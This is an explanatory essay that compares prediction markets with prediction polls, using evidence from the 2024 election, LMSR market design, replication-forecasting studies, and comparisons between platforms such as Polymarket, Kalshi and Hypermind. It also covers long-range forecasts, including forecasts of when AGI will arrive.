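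The 2024 US presidential election offers some evidence on market size. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored daily forecasts of the national race on the halved 0–1 scale. PredictIt, an exchange that caps each trader's stake at $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Four market-based forecasts without such a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three statistical models built on opinion polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

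One would expect this ranking if larger stakes improve prices, but it rests on a single event. Donald Trump won, so forecasts that gave him a higher probability scored better. A score of 0.219 corresponds to giving him about 53%, and 0.166 to about 59%. The 24 contracts on House districts that Kalshi opened six days before the election are more informative. They attracted less than $250,000 in total, and a poll-based model scored 0.192 on them, better than Kalshi's 0.241. Kalshi supplied the trading data for the study.

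Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) got nearly the reverse ranking for the same election in *Prediction Markets?*, which examined more than 2,500 markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. On PredictIt, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had by far the most money at stake. The exchanges listed different contracts, so Polymarket's may have been harder to predict. But prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges, which would not happen if traders were quickly exploiting every error.

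A 2026 analysis in Asterisk of Kalshi and Polymarket found that markets with more trading were more accurate only if they lasted 90 days or longer. The project's median question stayed open for 82 days, so on this evidence heavier trading might have helped with somewhat under half of its questions. The finding is a correlation, and popular questions may differ from neglected ones in other ways.

### A market that needs no matching orders

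An LMSR market, such as the one the project ran in its third season, sets its price with a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If the market maker has sold *y* contracts on yes and *n* on no, the price of a yes contract that pays $1 is

exp(*y*/*b*) / [exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)]

where exp is the exponential function and *b* is a constant that the operator chooses. Every purchase of yes raises the price, and a larger *b* makes it rise more slowly.

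Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 80% likely keeps buying until the price reaches 80 cents, because further contracts would cost more than she thinks they are worth. By then she has paid about $92 for 139 contracts. She gains $47 if the event happens and loses the $92 if it does not, so she expects to gain about $19.

A single trader has moved the price to her own estimate, whereas in a double auction she would have had nobody to trade with. The operator subsidizes the trading but can lose at most *b* times the natural logarithm of 2, or about $69 here. If the market uses play money, the operator loses no real money.

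The trader's profit or loss is also 100 times the change she made in the logarithm of the market's probability for the actual outcome. An LMSR market therefore scores each person on how much she improved a shared forecast, which makes it fairly similar to a prediction poll.

The 2024 follow-up by Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock used data from 1,300 forecasters on 147 questions. Robin Hanson, who invented the LMSR and belonged to a rival team in the tournament, summarises it in *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. By his account, the LMSR market beat the double auction and did about as well as the polls with the full aggregation algorithm, and those polls did better than polls with simpler aggregation.

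Much of the team polls' lead in the 2017 study therefore seems to have come from the weakness of double auctions with few traders. An organisation that can run an LMSR market may lose little accuracy by choosing it over a poll. Hanson also reports that extremizing made market prices more accurate, but Dana and colleagues had found no benefit for the third-season double auction, so whether extremizing helps may depend on the market and the questions.

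### Restricting the crowd to the best forecasters

The follow-up found a larger gain from selecting forecasters. According to Hanson, accuracy improved by roughly 14–18% when the researchers used only the forecasts of people who had been among the most accurate 2% of participants in an earlier year, whether those people came from a market or a poll. This gain is about as large as the team polls' original lead over the double auction, so the choice of forecasters seems to matter about as much as the choice of system.

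The researchers measured the gain in later years, so it can't just reflect a lucky first season. Selection may not explain all of it, though, because the project had its superforecasters work together, which may have improved their forecasts.

The follow-up advises managers to use smaller, elite crowds, and adds that a small crowd is less likely to leak confidential information. But to get 20 people from the top 2%, a manager must first recruit and score 1,000.

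Hanson accepts the advice for a private organisation that trusts whoever does the selecting. He is more worried about public institutions, where people distrust one another's motives. If market prices guided law or policy, interest groups would have a strong reason to influence who could trade, and the officials in charge might favour insiders.

Hanson uses the stock market to illustrate the problem. Suppose regulators let only the winners of a trading contest speculate in shares. Contestants could secretly pay for winning trades. The winners would also lose most of their income, because skilled speculators earn much of it from less skilled ones. Someone might then have to subsidise them to keep prices accurate. For public institutions, he recommends letting as many people as possible trade.

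Open markets already do some of this selection. The Jerusalem Post describes a working paper by Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, in which about 3% of traders accounted for most of the price movement towards the right answer. In Kalshi's 2024 election markets, Crane and Strumpf found that traders who each made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume. These traders also earned the highest returns, although heavy trading does not always indicate skill.

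Both sides have interests at stake. A reader's comment on the Overcoming Bias post points out that Mellers and Tetlock founded Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasting services. That business would benefit from advice to hire a small elite crowd. Hanson has long promoted prediction markets and designed the one that did well.

### Forecasting whether studies replicate

Researchers have also compared markets with surveys at predicting whether a published finding will hold up when someone repeats the study. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Participants, mostly academics, first gave their probabilities in a survey, then traded for about two weeks in an LMSR market whose tokens they could convert into money. The comparison includes only people who traded, so both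 methods drew on the same crowd.

If a forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success, the market was correct for 73% of the findings and the survey for 66%. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The market was more clearly ahead on mean absolute error, at 0.384 against 0.423 (p = 0.0003), but that measure favors extreme forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages.

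These surveys were much simpler than the project's prediction polls. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes them as unincentivised, so respondents had nothing to gain from being accurate. They answered before trading began and could not update later. The main results also use a plain average of their answers. Gordon and colleagues tried three other ways of combining them:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error |
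| --- | --- |
| Survey, plain average | 0.422 |
| Survey, median | 0.412 |
| Survey, more weight for people whose answers varied more between findings | 0.407 |
| Survey, share of people who expected the finding to replicate | 0.390 |
| Final market price | 0.384 |

The last of the survey methods removes most of the market's lead, but none of the methods uses forecasters' track records. Within that limit, the replication data agree with the project's findings that a market beats a plain average of the same people's opinions and that better aggregation reduces the difference.

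They also show how the project's algorithm could go wrong with a different crowd. The academics were too optimistic, expecting about 61% of findings to replicate when only 49% did. The survey average predicted success for 81 findings, and 48 of them (59%) replicated. Extremizing would have pushed all 81 forecasts higher, when they needed a downward correction. It would have helped with the other 22 findings, which were predicted to fail, because only two of them replicated.

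Other studies have found the two approaches about equally accurate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites one in which experts forecast the results of 22 tests of whether established theories held in new contexts. Surveys and markets were each right only half the time.

SCORE, a much larger programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, included a market and a project called repliCATS, in which groups held structured discussions of each claim, somewhat like the Good Judgment Project's team polls. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 78% for the market and 76% for the groups. Each figure comes from the measure on which that method did best, so both are favourable, and the difference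 of two percentage points is too small to show which method was better.

### Comparisons between public platforms

Public forecasting sites let researchers compare polls with larger and longer-running markets, but people choose which site to use and each site chooses its own questions. In Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016), Atanasov and Regina Joseph, both formerly of the Good Judgment Project, scored forecasts of that year's US presidential election. On the last day of the campaign, Good Judgment Open, a public prediction poll that grew out of the project, scored 0.56 on the 0–1 scale, and the play-money market Hypermind scored 0.61.

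Both scores are bad because both sites expected Hillary Clinton to win. They correspond to probabilities of about 75% and 78% for Clinton, so the poll's advantage was only three percentage points on one event. In the four states that every method had forecast, the two sites were virtually tied over the full period before the election. Atanasov and Joseph warn that a single election can't support strong statistical claims.

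Good Judgment Inc. later tested its professional superforecasters against Polymarket, after Polymarket's chief executive called his platform the most accurate thing "we have as mankind". Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim* compared the superforecasters' and Polymarket's probabilities that four central banks would raise, hold or cut interest rates at 25 meetings. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159. When each meeting was weighted equally, the scores were 0.102 and 0.126.

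Asterisk puts trading in US interest-rate markets on Kalshi and Polymarket at roughly $1 billion, so the result is some evidence that a large real-money market does not always beat a small panel. It is weaker evidence about polls as a method, because the superforecasters' error was 15% lower by day and 19% lower by meeting, which is about what the project gained just from selecting its best people. A market restricted to the same forecasters might have done equally well.

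The 1,756 forecasts also concern only 25 decisions, and forecasts from one day to the next are usually similar. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells these forecasts. He included every meeting for which both sources had data, but the company chose the subject, and its forecasters already had a strong record on it.

In July 2026, Hypermind published its own comparison, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), which analyses 1,141 of its markets over 12 years. Hypermind's traders use play money, get no refills if they lose it, and compete for a few thousand euros in prizes each year. Halfway through each market's life, Hypermind's average Brier score was 0.119 on the 0–1 scale, compared with 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi, which both use real money. After an adjustment for Hypermind's mix of topics, Polymarket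 scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151.

The adjustment is fragile because it triples the weight of economic questions in Kalshi's average, from 7% to 21%, and the sample has only about 13 such markets. Hypermind also scored each possible answer separately when a question had several. This tends to lower the average score, because many answers are long shots that traders can safely price near zero. This scoring method probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Hypermind's two-answer markets averaged about 0.125 over their lifetimes.

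The bigger problem is that the platforms had very few identical questions and ran their questions in different years and for different lengths of time. Servan-Schreiber calls the comparison only suggestive and concludes that the three platforms are in the same range of accuracy. This reading is reasonable and weakens the claim that a market needs real money to be accurate. Hypermind, which runs a play-money market that costs much less than its rivals, has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

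The Asterisk analysis had the same problem. Its author, a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, found too few shared questions to compare the real-money exchanges with Metaculus or with the play-money site Manifold. A fair test would need identical questions and forecasts from the same days. Separating the effect of the method from that of the crowd would also require randomly assigning forecasters to methods, which no public platform has done.

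### Forecasts years ahead

The project's questions usually resolved within months, so its results can't show which method is better for events years or decades away. One example is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but nobody can score either forecast yet.

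Over such long periods, tied-up money becomes a bigger problem for markets. In an example from Maresca, a trader expects a 20% return on a mispriced contract that pays out in five years. A bond yielding 4% a year would earn slightly more with far less risk, so she has no reason to correct the price.

Kalshi began paying interest on open bets in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. In Maresca's simulation, interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy caused by the two-year wait. When he wrote in February 2026, the policy had not yet had a long test in real markets, because no market lasting more than about a year and a half had paid interest from start to finish. The platforms also pay interest on a bet's current value, so a trader whose contract falls from 50 cents to 25 earns interest on only half of what she paid.

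Prediction polls do not tie up anyone's money, but their aggregation depends on questions that have already resolved. The project's algorithm used those questions to set how much weight to give each forecaster and how far to extremize the combined forecast. For a question about AGI, it would have to use settings from short-term questions, which may not suit a question on which everyone has seen much the same evidence and nobody has a track record.

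Forecasting skill may not carry over either. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament on existential risks in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured discussion.
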